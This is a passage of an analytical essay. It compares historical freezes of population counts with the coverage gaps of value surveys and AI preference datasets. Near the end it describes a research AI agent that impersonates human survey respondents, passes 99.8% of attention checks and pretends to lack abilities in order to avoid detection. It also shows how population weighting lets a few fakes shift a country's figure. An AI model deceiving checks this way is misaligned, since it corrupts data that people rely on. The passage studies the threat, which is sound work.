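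India only partly supports the idea that a freeze builds up a grievance. The people it disadvantages live mainly in the north, where Modi's party is strong, yet that party has just voted to extend it. The party may expect to gain in other ways. The bills also allow for new constituency boundaries within each state, which the opposition says the government will draw to its own advantage. The government denies this. WFTV's *India’s lower house passes landmark legislation to expand Parliament* reports that opposition parties have also attacked a revision of the voter lists that removed about 130 million names. With each state's share of seats fixed, much of the dispute has shifted to boundaries and voter lists within states.

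If the extension lasts its full term, no one under 80 will have been alive for the count that sets the shares.

### Lebanon's last census

Lebanon never passed a law to freeze its count. It simply stopped counting.

France created modern Lebanon in 1920 by joining mostly Muslim towns and farmland to Mount Lebanon, where at least two thirds of people were Christian. The new state's population was about half Christian and half Muslim. France planned to divide seats on a representative council between the religious communities by population, so a few percentage points mattered a great deal, and the easiest way to gain them was to count emigrants. About 131,000 people from the territory, most of them Christians, had emigrated, mainly to the Americas, as the local silk trade declined.

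*Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin 2009) shows how Lebanon's 1921 census treated emigrants. When officials calculated each religious group's share of the population, they included the 49,541 emigrants who still paid taxes in Lebanon and left out the rest. Christians made up 50.8% of residents and 82.5% of the taxpaying emigrants, so including those emigrants raised the Christian share to 53.4%. If the same proportion of the other emigrants were Christian, counting them all would have raised it to about 57%.

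Muslim leaders, who rejected the new borders, called for a boycott of that census. Ten years later some of them asked for another one, hoping it would give them a larger share of power. The 1932 census was chaotic, and here too there is strong evidence that all sides meant to influence the count. One Sunni leader urged Shia and Druze residents to register as Sunnis, and another told people to register as Syrians. Afterwards the head of the Maronite church, Lebanon's largest Christian community, complained that the census had falsely counted Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese. Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees, and the two sides also disagreed about the emigrants.

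Sources disagree even on the frozen count. Country Studies, a reference series, gives 861,399 Lebanese, including people living abroad. An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) gives 875,252, of whom 58.7% were Christian. The Monthly's *Restoration of Nationality Law* (2025) puts the Christian share at 65%. Politicians settled on six Christian seats in parliament for every five Muslim ones. Under an unwritten pact of 1943, they also reserved the presidency for a Maronite and the post of prime minister for a Sunni. The speaker of parliament has by custom been a Shia.

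No government has held a census since 1932. An official estimate for 1956 still found a Christian majority, but critics attacked it because it drew on the records of a welfare programme. An-Nahar reports an estimate that the number of Christian citizens has risen by 174.5% since 1932 and the number of Muslims by 785.1%. Applied to the 1932 shares, those increases would make Christians about 31% of citizens today. The Monthly gives 36%, and Jaulin uses 40%. All three figures are rough estimates, and this uncertainty benefits anyone who would lose by a proper count.

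The fifteen-year civil war that began in 1975 killed perhaps 150,000 people. Its causes included Muslim anger at the six-to-five ratio, the armed Palestinian groups in the country, and the ambitions of Syria and Israel. The peace agreement of 1989 split parliament evenly between Christians and Muslims and moved power from the president to the cabinet. Still, headcounts may matter less than people think. Jaulin quotes the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who considers the Lebanese obsession with them misplaced. Christians held half the seats after the war, but under the electoral districts of 1992 and 1996, Muslim voters elected most of the Christian members.

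Lebanon's communities have kept competing over numbers despite the freeze. Christian parties campaigned for years to let the descendants of emigrants reclaim Lebanese nationality, and they won a law allowing it in 2015. The Monthly reports that they saw it as a way to restore the balance between the religions. Governments have refused citizenship to most Palestinian refugees, who are largely Sunni, to keep them from shifting that balance. Every community still has reason to keep up its numbers because nobody has ruled out a future count.

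The even split remains in force, although the 1989 agreement called for parliament to phase out religious quotas. In March 2026 parliament postponed the May elections until 2028 because of the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, and the Constitutional Council upheld the delay, according to International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2026).

### New Caledonia's closed roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, froze its list of voters. Its indigenous people, the Kanak, had become a minority, partly because of French policy. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that large-scale immigration from mainland France and Réunion would ward off Kanak nationalism by shifting the balance between the communities. Today about 41% of the population identify as Kanak.

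Violence in the 1980s brought the territory close to civil war. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 promised it more self-government and up to three referendums on independence, and restricted the vote in provincial elections. The accord left unclear whether anyone who had lived there for ten years could vote, or whether only people who had settled by 1998, and their children, could ever join the roll. The Constitutional Council in Paris took the first view and independence parties insisted on the second, which France adopted by amending its constitution in 2007.

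In 1999, New Caledonia's residence rule excluded 8,338 people from provincial elections, about 7.5% of those who could vote in French national elections there. By 2023 it excluded 42,596, or 19.3%, including adults born in the territory whose parents had arrived too late. The provincial elections also fill the territory's Congress, which passes local laws and chooses its government. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a ten-year residence rule in 2005, partly because the territory was in transition towards a new status. That argument weakens the longer the transition lasts. Voters rejected independence in all three referendums, though most Kanak boycotted the last one, in December 2021.

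French loyalists then argued that the transition was over. In 2024 the government in Paris proposed to admit to the electoral roll everyone born in New Caledonia and everyone who had lived there for ten years, adding about 25,000 voters. Riots broke out on 13 May, as the National Assembly debated the bill. Fourteen people died, and the damage exceeded two billion euros. President Macron suspended the reform in June, and his new prime minister dropped it that autumn.

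The rioters were mostly young Kanak, the group the freeze protected, while the residents it excluded had sued, lobbied and marched. A freeze can evidently create a grievance among the people it leaves out, and another among the people it protects when someone tries to lift it. In New Caledonia, the second led to far more violence.

In July 2025 negotiators from both camps signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris, to create a "State of New Caledonia" within France and open the roll to long-term residents. The main independence alliance, the FLNKS, disowned it the next month. Other parties signed a supplement in January 2026 without the FLNKS. Opening the roll as agreed requires another amendment to the French constitution, and the 2007 rule still applied when the parties signed the supplement.

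The freeze probably removed one motive for a new Messmer plan, since later arrivals couldn't vote in the elections that mattered most locally. But nobody has shown that any French government after 1998 wanted to repeat the plan, so the freeze may have deterred little.

### Voters who crossed into Kansas

The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 let the settlers of two American territories decide whether to allow slavery, which gave both sides of the slavery dispute a reason to influence who moved there. Kansas, one of the territories, bordered Missouri, a slave state. That November, Missouri senator David Atchison told an audience that if each Missouri county sent 500 young men over the border to vote, they would decide the question peacefully.

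A congressional committee later judged that 1,729 of the roughly 2,800 votes in the first election, for a delegate to Congress, were illegal. The proslavery candidate would probably have won without them. The more important election, in March 1855, was for a legislature. More than 6,300 people voted, though a census a few weeks earlier had found only 2,905 eligible voters in the territory. The committee judged 4,908 of the votes illegal. Two of its three members opposed the spread of slavery, but the turnout was more than twice the number of eligible voters, which is evidence of fraud whatever the members' views.

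The governor had defined a resident as someone who lived in Kansas and meant to stay, and the Missourians argued that no one could say what a man meant to do. They also pointed out that the New England Emigrant Aid Company was recruiting settlers to make Kansas a free state. The company did want the settlers' votes, but most of the people it sent built houses and lived with the results of the election, while most of the Missourians went home within a day or two.

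The new legislature wrote a harsh slave code, opponents set up a rival government, and dozens of people died in the fighting that followed. In an 1857 election, a hamlet with a handful of houses reported more than 1,500 votes, many under names copied from a Cincinnati directory. But in August 1858 voters rejected a proslavery constitution by 11,300 to 1,788, and Kansas entered the Union as a free state in 1861. Real settlers had come to far outnumber the fraudulent votes, as the population rose from about 8,600 in early 1855 to 107,000 in 1860, mostly through people from the Midwest who came for land.

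Kansas had no freeze. Closing the roll at the 1855 census would have kept out the Missourians, but it would also have left out more than nine in ten of the people living in Kansas five years later.

### Who is a Western Saharan?

In Western Sahara, 1974 was a convenient date at which to freeze the count. Spain's census that year counted 73,497 Sahrawis. The next year, Morocco sent some 350,000 unarmed civilians across the border to press its claim. Most of them soon went home, but Moroccan troops and settlers followed, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence, fought Morocco until 1991. Under the ceasefire, the UN was to hold a referendum within months, with an electorate based on the Spanish census.

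Then Morocco put forward about 120,000 more names. It argued, with some truth, that Spain's officials had missed nomads and families who had fled north during earlier fighting. Polisario wanted to stay close to the 1974 list because everyone assumed the added people would vote for Morocco. The UN eventually agreed to consider people not on the list who could show that they, or in some cases their fathers, came from the territory.

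To test the claims, UN staff interviewed applicants one by one, while tribal elders from each side vouched for them or denied knowing them. Few applicants had papers. By the end of 1999 the UN had interviewed 198,469 people and accepted 86,386. Of about 51,000 applicants from one disputed set of tribes, roughly 2,100 qualified. Rejected applicants lodged some 131,000 appeals, nearly all from the Moroccan side, and hearing them would have taken years. The UN abandoned the process, and the referendum has never taken place.

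In 1991 Morocco moved tens of thousands of people into Western Sahara and housed them in tent camps, fairly clearly so that they could apply to vote. Frank Ruddy, an American who had helped run the UN's identification commission, told Congress in 1995 that Morocco controlled who could register and intimidated applicants. Polisario had its own motive for keeping the voter list short, but much less power over the territory.

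I doubt the voter list was the real obstacle. In 2003 the UN's envoy, James Baker, proposed a final vote open to everyone who had lived in Western Sahara since the end of 1999, including many Moroccan settlers. Polisario accepted the plan. Morocco refused it even though the electorate would have been so favourable to it, so it is probably unwilling to risk any vote on independence. Since October 2025 the UN Security Council has treated self-rule under Morocco as the basis for talks.

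The case is still evidence against the idea that a past date settles who counts, because both sides accepted 1974 as the date and then spent most of a decade arguing about who had been there.

### Births as a political strategy

Much of the research on the role of births in group rivalry starts from *The Demographic Struggle for Power* (1997), by the economist Milica Bookman. She argued that ethnic groups compete over their relative size wherever size brings power or money. The methods she listed are skewed censuses, incentives to have children, assimilation, expulsion, new borders and economic pressure on rivals to leave.

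The demographer Paul Morland, in *Demographic Engineering* (2014), divides such methods into hard ones, which change how many people are born, die or move, and soft ones, which change borders or labels and leave people where they are. Northern Ireland had both. In 1920 unionist leaders preferred six counties, where about two thirds of people were Protestant, to all nine counties of Ulster, where the Protestant majority was slim. Catholics then had larger families for decades, but they also emigrated more, partly because of discrimination in jobs and housing. Their share of the population rose only from 33.5% in 1926 to 34.9% in 1961, so the border had affected the religious balance far more than births had.

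People often cite French Canada as an example of births used as a weapon. The phrase "revenge of the cradle", a slogan for outgrowing the English, dates from around the First World War, but French Canadians had been having very large families since long before then. Despite these births, people of French origin made up about 31% of Canada's population in 1871 and 30% in 1961, because immigration kept adding to the non-French population. Quebec's birth rate then collapsed within a generation.

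Critics of this research doubt that couples have children for their group's sake. A family bears the whole burden of raising another child and adds almost nothing to its group's total, so even a keen nationalist has reason to leave it to others. In *Confronting Saffron Demography* (2006), Patricia and Roger Jeffery make a related argument about India, where Hindu nationalists have long accused Muslims of trying to outbreed Hindus. They attribute most of the gap in family size to region, poverty and schooling. Later figures support them. Muslim women in India had about 1.1 more children than Hindu women in the early 1990s, and about 0.4 more by 2019–21. The gap also closed in Israel, where Muslims went from more than nine children per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than three, about as many as Jewish Israelis now have.

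The political scientist Eric Kaufmann avoids this objection because his argument doesn't need a plan. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) he points to strict religious communities such as Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who average more than six children per woman and lose few of them to secular life. They have large families because they think God wants them to, and their share of the population grows whether or not they intend it. But his projection depends on their birth rates staying high. Youssef Courbage and Emmanuel Todd showed in 2007 how fast birth rates had fallen across the Muslim world, where many observers had thought religion would keep them high. The same could happen to smaller sects, though it hasn't happened to the ultra-Orthodox so far.

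The evidence of intent is therefore much better for governments than for parents. Baum can reasonably list Israel's fertility policy among the ways of manipulating a count, because officials have stated its purpose. But their statements are little evidence of why any particular couple in Haifa has a third child. Births also change a count slowly, as the arithmetic of headcounts showed, so a politician who wants a quick change needs another method.

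### Nigeria's inflated returns

Inflating a census count is much easier than raising more children. At independence in 1960, Nigeria divided seats in its federal parliament among three regions by population, and the North had more than half of them. The first returns from the 1962 census reportedly gave the southern regions a slight majority, with some eastern districts claiming that their populations had more than doubled in a decade. The British official in charge thought the northern figures were plausible and many of the eastern ones were false. Northern officials then checked their own figures and reported another 8.5 million people.

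The government scrapped that census and held another in 1963, which counted 55.7 million people, up from about 30 million in the early 1950s. That implies growth of nearly 6% a year, roughly twice what births could have supplied. The North had 53.5% of the population and received 167 of the 312 seats. The 1973 count was worse, giving the North 64%, and a new military ruler cancelled the results in 1975. The 1991 census found only 89 million people, at a time when most estimates exceeded 110 million, which seemed to confirm that the earlier totals had been inflated.

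The 2006 census counted 9.4 million people in Kano, the largest northern state, and 9.1 million in Lagos. Lagos had run its own count and claimed 17.6 million. Population affects a state's share of federal revenue and its seats, so both state governments had good reason to want a high number, and neither figure deserves much trust. In 2013 the head of the national population commission said that Nigeria had not had a credible census since 1816, and he lost his job soon afterwards.

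The counts were almost certainly padded, since no population grows that fast through births. It is harder to say who ordered the padding, and it could have happened without a national order. Local officials on every side had the motive and the opportunity, and each could assume that the others were cheating and that an honest return would therefore lose their own people money and seats.

Nigeria's government called off a census planned for May 2023 shortly before it was due to begin. The country's federal constituencies date from the 1990s, so it has drifted into a freeze, much as Lebanon did.

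### How well the freezes held

Freezing a count removes the incentive to add people only if those who would add them believe the freeze will last. In New Caledonia the rule was in the constitution and late arrivals could see that they would never vote locally, so it probably discouraged settlement for political ends. Lebanon's politicians have kept fighting over nationality because a new census is always possible. India's birth rates fell, but probably for reasons other than the freeze. In Western Sahara the count was tied to the population of 1974, which no one could increase afterward, so Morocco tried to add evidence about who had belonged to it.

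The evidence that grievance over a frozen count grows with time is strongest in Lebanon and New Caledonia, and so far weak in India. In New Caledonia and India, the loudest protests came from the people the freeze favours, when a government proposed to end it. Anyone planning a temporary freeze should expect similar protests, because after thirty or fifty years people feel they own a share that began as a concession.

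None of these freezes has become permanent by consent. India's comes closest. Large majorities passed two extensions, but each had an end date, and the latest needed side deals with regional parties. Lebanon's parties changed the ratio after a war, and New Caledonia's roll was part of a transition that was supposed to end. Kansas and Nigeria never agreed on a freeze.

These notorious cases were included because they went wrong, so they don't show how often such rules fail. Åland and South Tyrol have somewhat similar rules and have been peaceful for decades. In the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking part of Finland, only people with a special local status can vote for the islands' parliament. Newcomers can normally gain that status after five years if they are Finnish citizens and speak Swedish. South Tyrol, in northern Italy, divides public jobs between its language groups according to their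 size, which it updates at each census. Neither is a true freeze, since Åland admits newcomers and South Tyrol keeps counting, and this may be part of why both have stayed peaceful.

A frozen value record would be stricter than any of these, because it would fix people's answers as well as each group's weight. Tamil Nadu still has the 39 seats based on its 1971 population, but the people who vote for them today were mostly born after that count, and they can change their minds at every election. India has in effect fixed each state's weight while still asking living voters, and a value record could do the same.

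## Who is in the value surveys and AI datasets that exist

Two academic networks, the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, have the most practice at reaching people and asking what they value. Since 1981 they have interviewed people about family, work, religion and politics, mostly in their own homes. Their combined data weren't collected with AI in mind, but they are the closest thing to a record of what humanity values. AI companies and researchers have made newer datasets, usually from people who are easier to find.

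### The household surveys

The latest joint file from the European Values Study and the World Values Survey holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German institute that archives the European surveys. AI papers often call this file the Integrated Values Survey, but the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* uses that name for a longer series going back to 1981.

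The World Values Survey's target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their nationality or language. Countries with a lower voting age may start at 16 or 17. In the United States, this population includes unauthorised immigrants, whom the Census Bureau now proposes to leave out of the count used to allocate House seats. It excludes children, whom the census counts.

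Both networks use probability samples, in which people are selected by chance and researchers can work out each person's odds of selection. The World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on Myanmar describes one such sample. Researchers drew 37 townships at random, giving larger ones a better chance, and then 100 urban wards and villages within them. In each place, interviewers started from a landmark such as a school or pagoda and called at every third house. They used a random grid to choose which adult to interview. They completed 12 interviews in each place, for a sample of 1,200.

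If researchers had drawn those 1,200 people independently, the margin of error would be at most about 2.8 percentage points. Neighbours tend to think alike, however, so twelve interviews in one village tell us less than twelve in different villages. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of interviews in each place and r measures how similar neighbours' answers are. If r is 0.05, the variance rises by 55% and the margin of error to about 3.5 points. That is still good enough for most purposes, but the margin doesn't include coverage error.

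### Adults the surveys miss

Some adults are missing from the surveys because a rule excludes them. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* lists prisons, military settlements, hospitals and hotels among the places where interviewers did not go. In Myanmar the rules excluded lodgers, guests and anyone who didn't come home at least once a week, which must have left out many migrant workers. Interviewers visit households, so they miss people who sleep on the street.

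A sampling frame can also be narrower than the population it is meant to cover. According to the World Values Survey Association's note on New Zealand, the frame there is the electoral roll, which includes only citizens and permanent residents. A foreign student who has lived in Auckland for two years belongs to the target population but cannot be selected.

Other adults are missing because reaching them would cost too much or put interviewers in danger. According to WVS Indonesia, national teams must cover at least 95% of the population but may drop regions with less than 1–3% of it. South Korea's team left out the island of Jeju on these grounds, according to the Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. Myanmar's team left out four states with about 9% of the country's adults, partly because of fighting and partly to save time and money. One of them, Rakhine, was in the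 original plan until war there made interviews impossible.

The true gap in Myanmar was larger than 9%. The researchers used the 2014 census to draw their sample, and census officials had refused to count people who called themselves Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine. The government estimated that the census had missed about 1.2 million people. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, and most live in camps rather than private households. A Rohingya refugee would therefore almost certainly be missing from both countries' samples.

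Lebanon's sampling frame was also incomplete. The Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* reports that it listed 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing 8% were in the southern suburbs of Beirut, which are mostly Shia, and in the part of the south that Israel occupied until 2000. The omission may have been unintentional, but it is awkward in a country whose communities have argued about their relative size for a century.

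Refusal is harder to see in the data. When someone in Myanmar declined an interview, or three visits found nobody at home, the interviewer moved on to a replacement household. The sample still reached 1,200, but it left out the views of the people who refused. If they tend to distrust strangers, for example, the survey will overstate how much people trust each other. Officials can also refuse access, and the Myanmar team could replace a township if the authorities kept interviewers out. The team also deleted some questions as too sensitive.

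Whole countries are also missing. The 92 include only four from sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), so about two thirds of that region's people live in countries with no survey. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, Sudan, Algeria, Saudi Arabia, Afghanistan and North Korea are absent. Worldwide, roughly one person in six lives in a country the file omits. Money, war and government hostility each explain some of these gaps, but poverty and repression are not the only causes, since Belgium and Ireland are missing too.

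The gaps will change as new survey rounds are completed. The World Values Survey began a new round in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, and the European network began its own in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. South Africa is back in the new World Values Survey round with a sample about three times the usual size (Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* describes the fieldwork). A designer who permanently fixed a record using the current data would exclude South Africans, who could be included by waiting a few years.

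### Datasets from paid raters

AI developers mostly learn preferences from people they pay to compare chatbot answers, and these groups can be tiny. A widely used dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, made by 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Each person made about 1,470 comparisons on average.

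In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to include a wider range of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants described their values in a questionnaire and then talked to 21 language models, often about something controversial, and rated the replies. The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see whose preferences they are using.

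PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but more than 40% of them come from the United States and the United Kingdom, which have about 5% of the world's people. This is because Kirk and colleagues wanted samples from those two countries that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and Prolific required at least 300 people for each. The two samples make up 600 of the 1,500 participants, which makes PRISM less representative of the world as a whole.

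Kirk and colleagues set up 33 national studies wherever Prolific had more than one eligible worker, and tried to balance participants across world regions. They acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated. When researchers invited the participants back for *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 returned, and nearly half of them lived in the US or the UK. Thirty-one lived in New Zealand, but neither India nor China was among the ten most common countries of residence.

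Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, chose depth over breadth for their own dataset, Community Alignment. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. Two thirds of their comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced within each country by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this subset representative because it doesn't match the population on education or region. Their separate survey of 15,000 people, commissioned from the polling company YouGov, does match on both.

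A rater can be in a dataset and still have no way to express what she values. If a religious woman tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss and all four replies are secular, her choice reveals nothing about her faith. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four replies generated by one model in the usual way includes at least one that favours traditional values only about 15% of the time. Using several models helps little, because nearly all of the 21 they tested lean towards secular and individualist answers in English. When they asked a model to write four replies that reflect different values, the figure rose to 60%, and they used this method for the Community Alignment dataset.

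### Survey answers rewritten for training

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) try to combine the reach of the household surveys with the format that AI training needs. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the joint file and gave a language model each person's demographic details and answers. The model wrote a dilemma that the person might bring to a chatbot, with one reply the person would like and one they would not. They then expanded the replies into ordinary chatbot prose. All the text in the dataset is in English.

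Agarwal and colleagues count about 500,000 of these examples in the dataset, although five examples for each of 41 groups of questions and 2,000 people would make 410,000. The examples record the opinions of only 2,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 per country because simulations showed that a sample of that size would nearly always match the country's mix of sex, age and education. Matching those demographics doesn't make the estimates of opinion precise. With 100 people the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 3 for the full national samples they started from.

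They also dropped 18 of the 59 groups of questions, keeping those about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for. They kept a question on whether children should learn obedience but dropped one on belief in God. This makes sense for training a chatbot to give advice, but it leaves a large gap in the record of what people value, since many people would rank God first.

The generated text preserves some of the differences between countries in the survey answers. For five of the countries, a simple classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the generated text, compared with 20% by guessing. But the respondents never saw the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen the replies the model assigned to them. Zimbabwe is the only sub-Saharan country of the 20, and the dataset has as many respondents from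 Iceland as from India.

### Online panels and company users

The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known attempt to record the world's moral preferences for machines. From 2016, visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Anyone could take part, and the visitors who gave their details were mostly young, male and educated.

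Companies now ask people more directly how AI should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI published a study in which about 1,000 people in some 20 countries ranked possible answers to contentious prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the parts that people disagreed with. This is a rare case in which a company can point to specific rules that public input changed. The participants were paid online recruits who could work in English.

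Anthropic's project was far larger. In December 2025 it invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview about what they hoped for and feared from AI, and in March 2026 it published findings from 80,508 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews, which made that scale affordable. This may also have influenced the answers, because even neutral conversations with chatbots can slightly shift people's stated priorities for a while.

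The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, runs a series called Global Dialogues. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI, in several languages, and vote on one another's answers. Repeating the rounds makes it possible to track changes in opinion, but the participants still come from people who have signed up for online research.

| Dataset | People | How researchers found them | Countries | Languages |
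|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint EVS/WVS file | 156,658 | Mostly random samples of households | 92 | Main national languages |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Crowdwork site | 75 (by birth) | English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Data-labelling company | 5 | 5 |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | Subsample of the joint file | 20 | English text |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 | Paid online recruits | About 20 | English |
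| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 | Claude users who accepted an invitation | 159 | 70 |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 a round | Online panels | Dozens | Several |

None of these projects set out to survey anyone under 18, except household surveys in the few countries with a lower voting age. This leaves out about 2.4 billion people, three in ten worldwide. The projects also leave out prisoners, who number roughly 11 million. By the rule for coverage error, this second omission can shift a worldwide average by at most about 0.14 points. But an AI that advises on parole would affect prisoners more than anyone else, so leaving them out matters even if it has little effect on the average.

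A project can interview prisoners and fourteen-year-olds if it changes its rules and gets the necessary consent. Reaching remote districts and adding countries mostly takes money. War and refusal are harder to overcome, because money can't make Rakhine safe or get a suspicious person to open the door.

### What each sample can support

Sample size is a poor guide to whose values a dataset represents. Anthropic interviewed more than fifty times as many people as took part in PRISM, but they all already used Claude and were willing to talk to it at length. The results may be excellent evidence about that group, but they provide little information about people who avoid AI, whose views on how it should behave matter just as much.

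A household survey of 1,200 people supports claims about a country's adults, within its margin of error and apart from the exclusions above. Claims about humanity also require deciding how much weight to give each country and what to assume about countries that weren't surveyed.

Samples of crowdworkers can't show how common a value is in a wider population, because nobody knows how likely a given person was to join Prolific. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in as many as a quarter. That doesn't mean half of humanity wants truthful AI above all. The paper's finding that people mean different things by truthfulness is more reliable, because it requires only a varied group. Some participants wanted cited sources,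 others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views.

Even a dataset weighted to match the census can get a country's average right while misrepresenting every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the same error in a model, using two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. Designers therefore have to say which groups they claim to represent and check each one separately.

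Finding more representative samples seems harder than Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest. They call it "a relatively straightforward problem to solve", at least compared with deciding what to align AI to. The values surveys have had more than forty years, experienced staff and no need to make a profit, but they still have no recent data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their models, but Prolific didn't have enough participants in those countries.

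### Respondents who aren't people

Online panels got false answers long before chatbots. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12% of adults under 30 in one opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Researchers responded to false answers with attention checks, such as a question that tells people to tick a particular box. Zhang and colleagues used these checks, as did Agarwal and colleagues.

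In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that these checks no longer work against a determined cheat. He built an AI agent that answers as a person of a given age, education and politics, and uses its earlier answers to stay consistent. It pauses for as long as such a person would need to read each question, moves the mouse, and types with occasional mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks. When a question was designed to catch machines by asking for something few humans could do, the agent answered as if it couldn't do it.

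Each fake response cost about five cents to produce, far less than panels usually pay a respondent. Westwood estimated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls were close, so small shifts mattered more than they would on most questions about values.

Westwood's work shows that this can be done, but not how often it happens. There is better evidence on how often real people get help from AI. The sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants not to use AI, but had to rely largely on their honesty.

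Fake respondents distort a value record most where real respondents are few. Suppose a project has 1,500 participants who split evenly on some question. Five fake participants who all answer yes move the result by less than 0.2 points. Now suppose the five all claim to live in a country with 20 real participants and 5% of the world's population, and the designers weight countries by population. The fakes raise that country's figure from 50% to 60% and the world's by half a point, about three times as much as without weighting. Designers need weighting for fairness between countries, but an attacker can use the weights to choose which country to target.

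A person can distort an online survey with only a few accounts and a little money.

Household interviews are much safer from fake answers because interviewers meet respondents in person. Interviewers can still invent answers to avoid a visit, so supervisors in Myanmar checked at least 30% of each interviewer's work. A few countries in the joint file, including Canada and the Netherlands, used online questionnaires, but they finished before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. India's interviews took place later, in 2023, but were face to face. The file is one of the last large value records that AI respondents had almost no chance to contaminate, which gives designers another reason not to freeze a record late.

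### Proving that each respondent is one person

One remedy is proof of personhood, a way to show online that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. In 2024 a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government, would check each person once and give them a digital credential. A survey could then confirm that a respondent holds a valid credential and hasn't already answered, without learning who they are. People running different surveys couldn't combine their records to track the same person.

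The best-known working system is run by World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People look into a metal sphere that scans their irises, and the system compares the resulting code with earlier ones to check that they haven't signed up before. Regulators in Kenya, Spain and Indonesia have each ordered World to stop, mainly over how it handles biometric data.

Any such check would exclude some real people along with the fakes. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them children whose births nobody registered. They would fail any test based on documents. World accepts only adults, and its scanners are mostly in cities. Others could pass but would stay away, such as an immigrant without legal status who doesn't want a scan of her eyes in a database.

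The people most likely to fail an identity check are often those whom existing surveys already miss. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, so a credential that depended on national papers would exclude them for the same reason the census did. Biometric checks could do better. The United Nations refugee agency already uses fingerprints and iris scans to register Rohingya in Bangladesh and issues them cards.

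Another weakness of these credentials is that they can't show whether the holder wrote the answers or pasted them from a chatbot. They would limit each person to one response, which would stop a single attacker with a thousand accounts, but people can sell their credentials. In 2023, journalists reported a black market in World accounts, with buyers in China paying for iris scans taken in poorer countries. A project that could afford it would do better to send interviewers, at least where it has few respondents and each answer carries a great deal of weight.

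## People offline and speakers of low-resource languages

Most AI projects look for respondents online because interviewers are expensive. But the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion, about a quarter of humanity, do not.

| Group | Share using the internet in 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
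| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |

Internet use varies just as widely by region. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts the share of people online at 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States and 77% in Asia and the Pacific. In Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet countries, the share ranges from 88% to 93%.

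Lack of signal keeps few people offline, since 97% of humanity lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* reports that mobile broadband covers 92% of people in Africa but only 28% use it on a device of their own. It lists expensive handsets and a lack of digital skills among the causes. In the least developed countries, a basic data plan costs about 6% of average income. Building more masts will therefore not be enough to bring most offline people into an online survey.

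### Languages with little text

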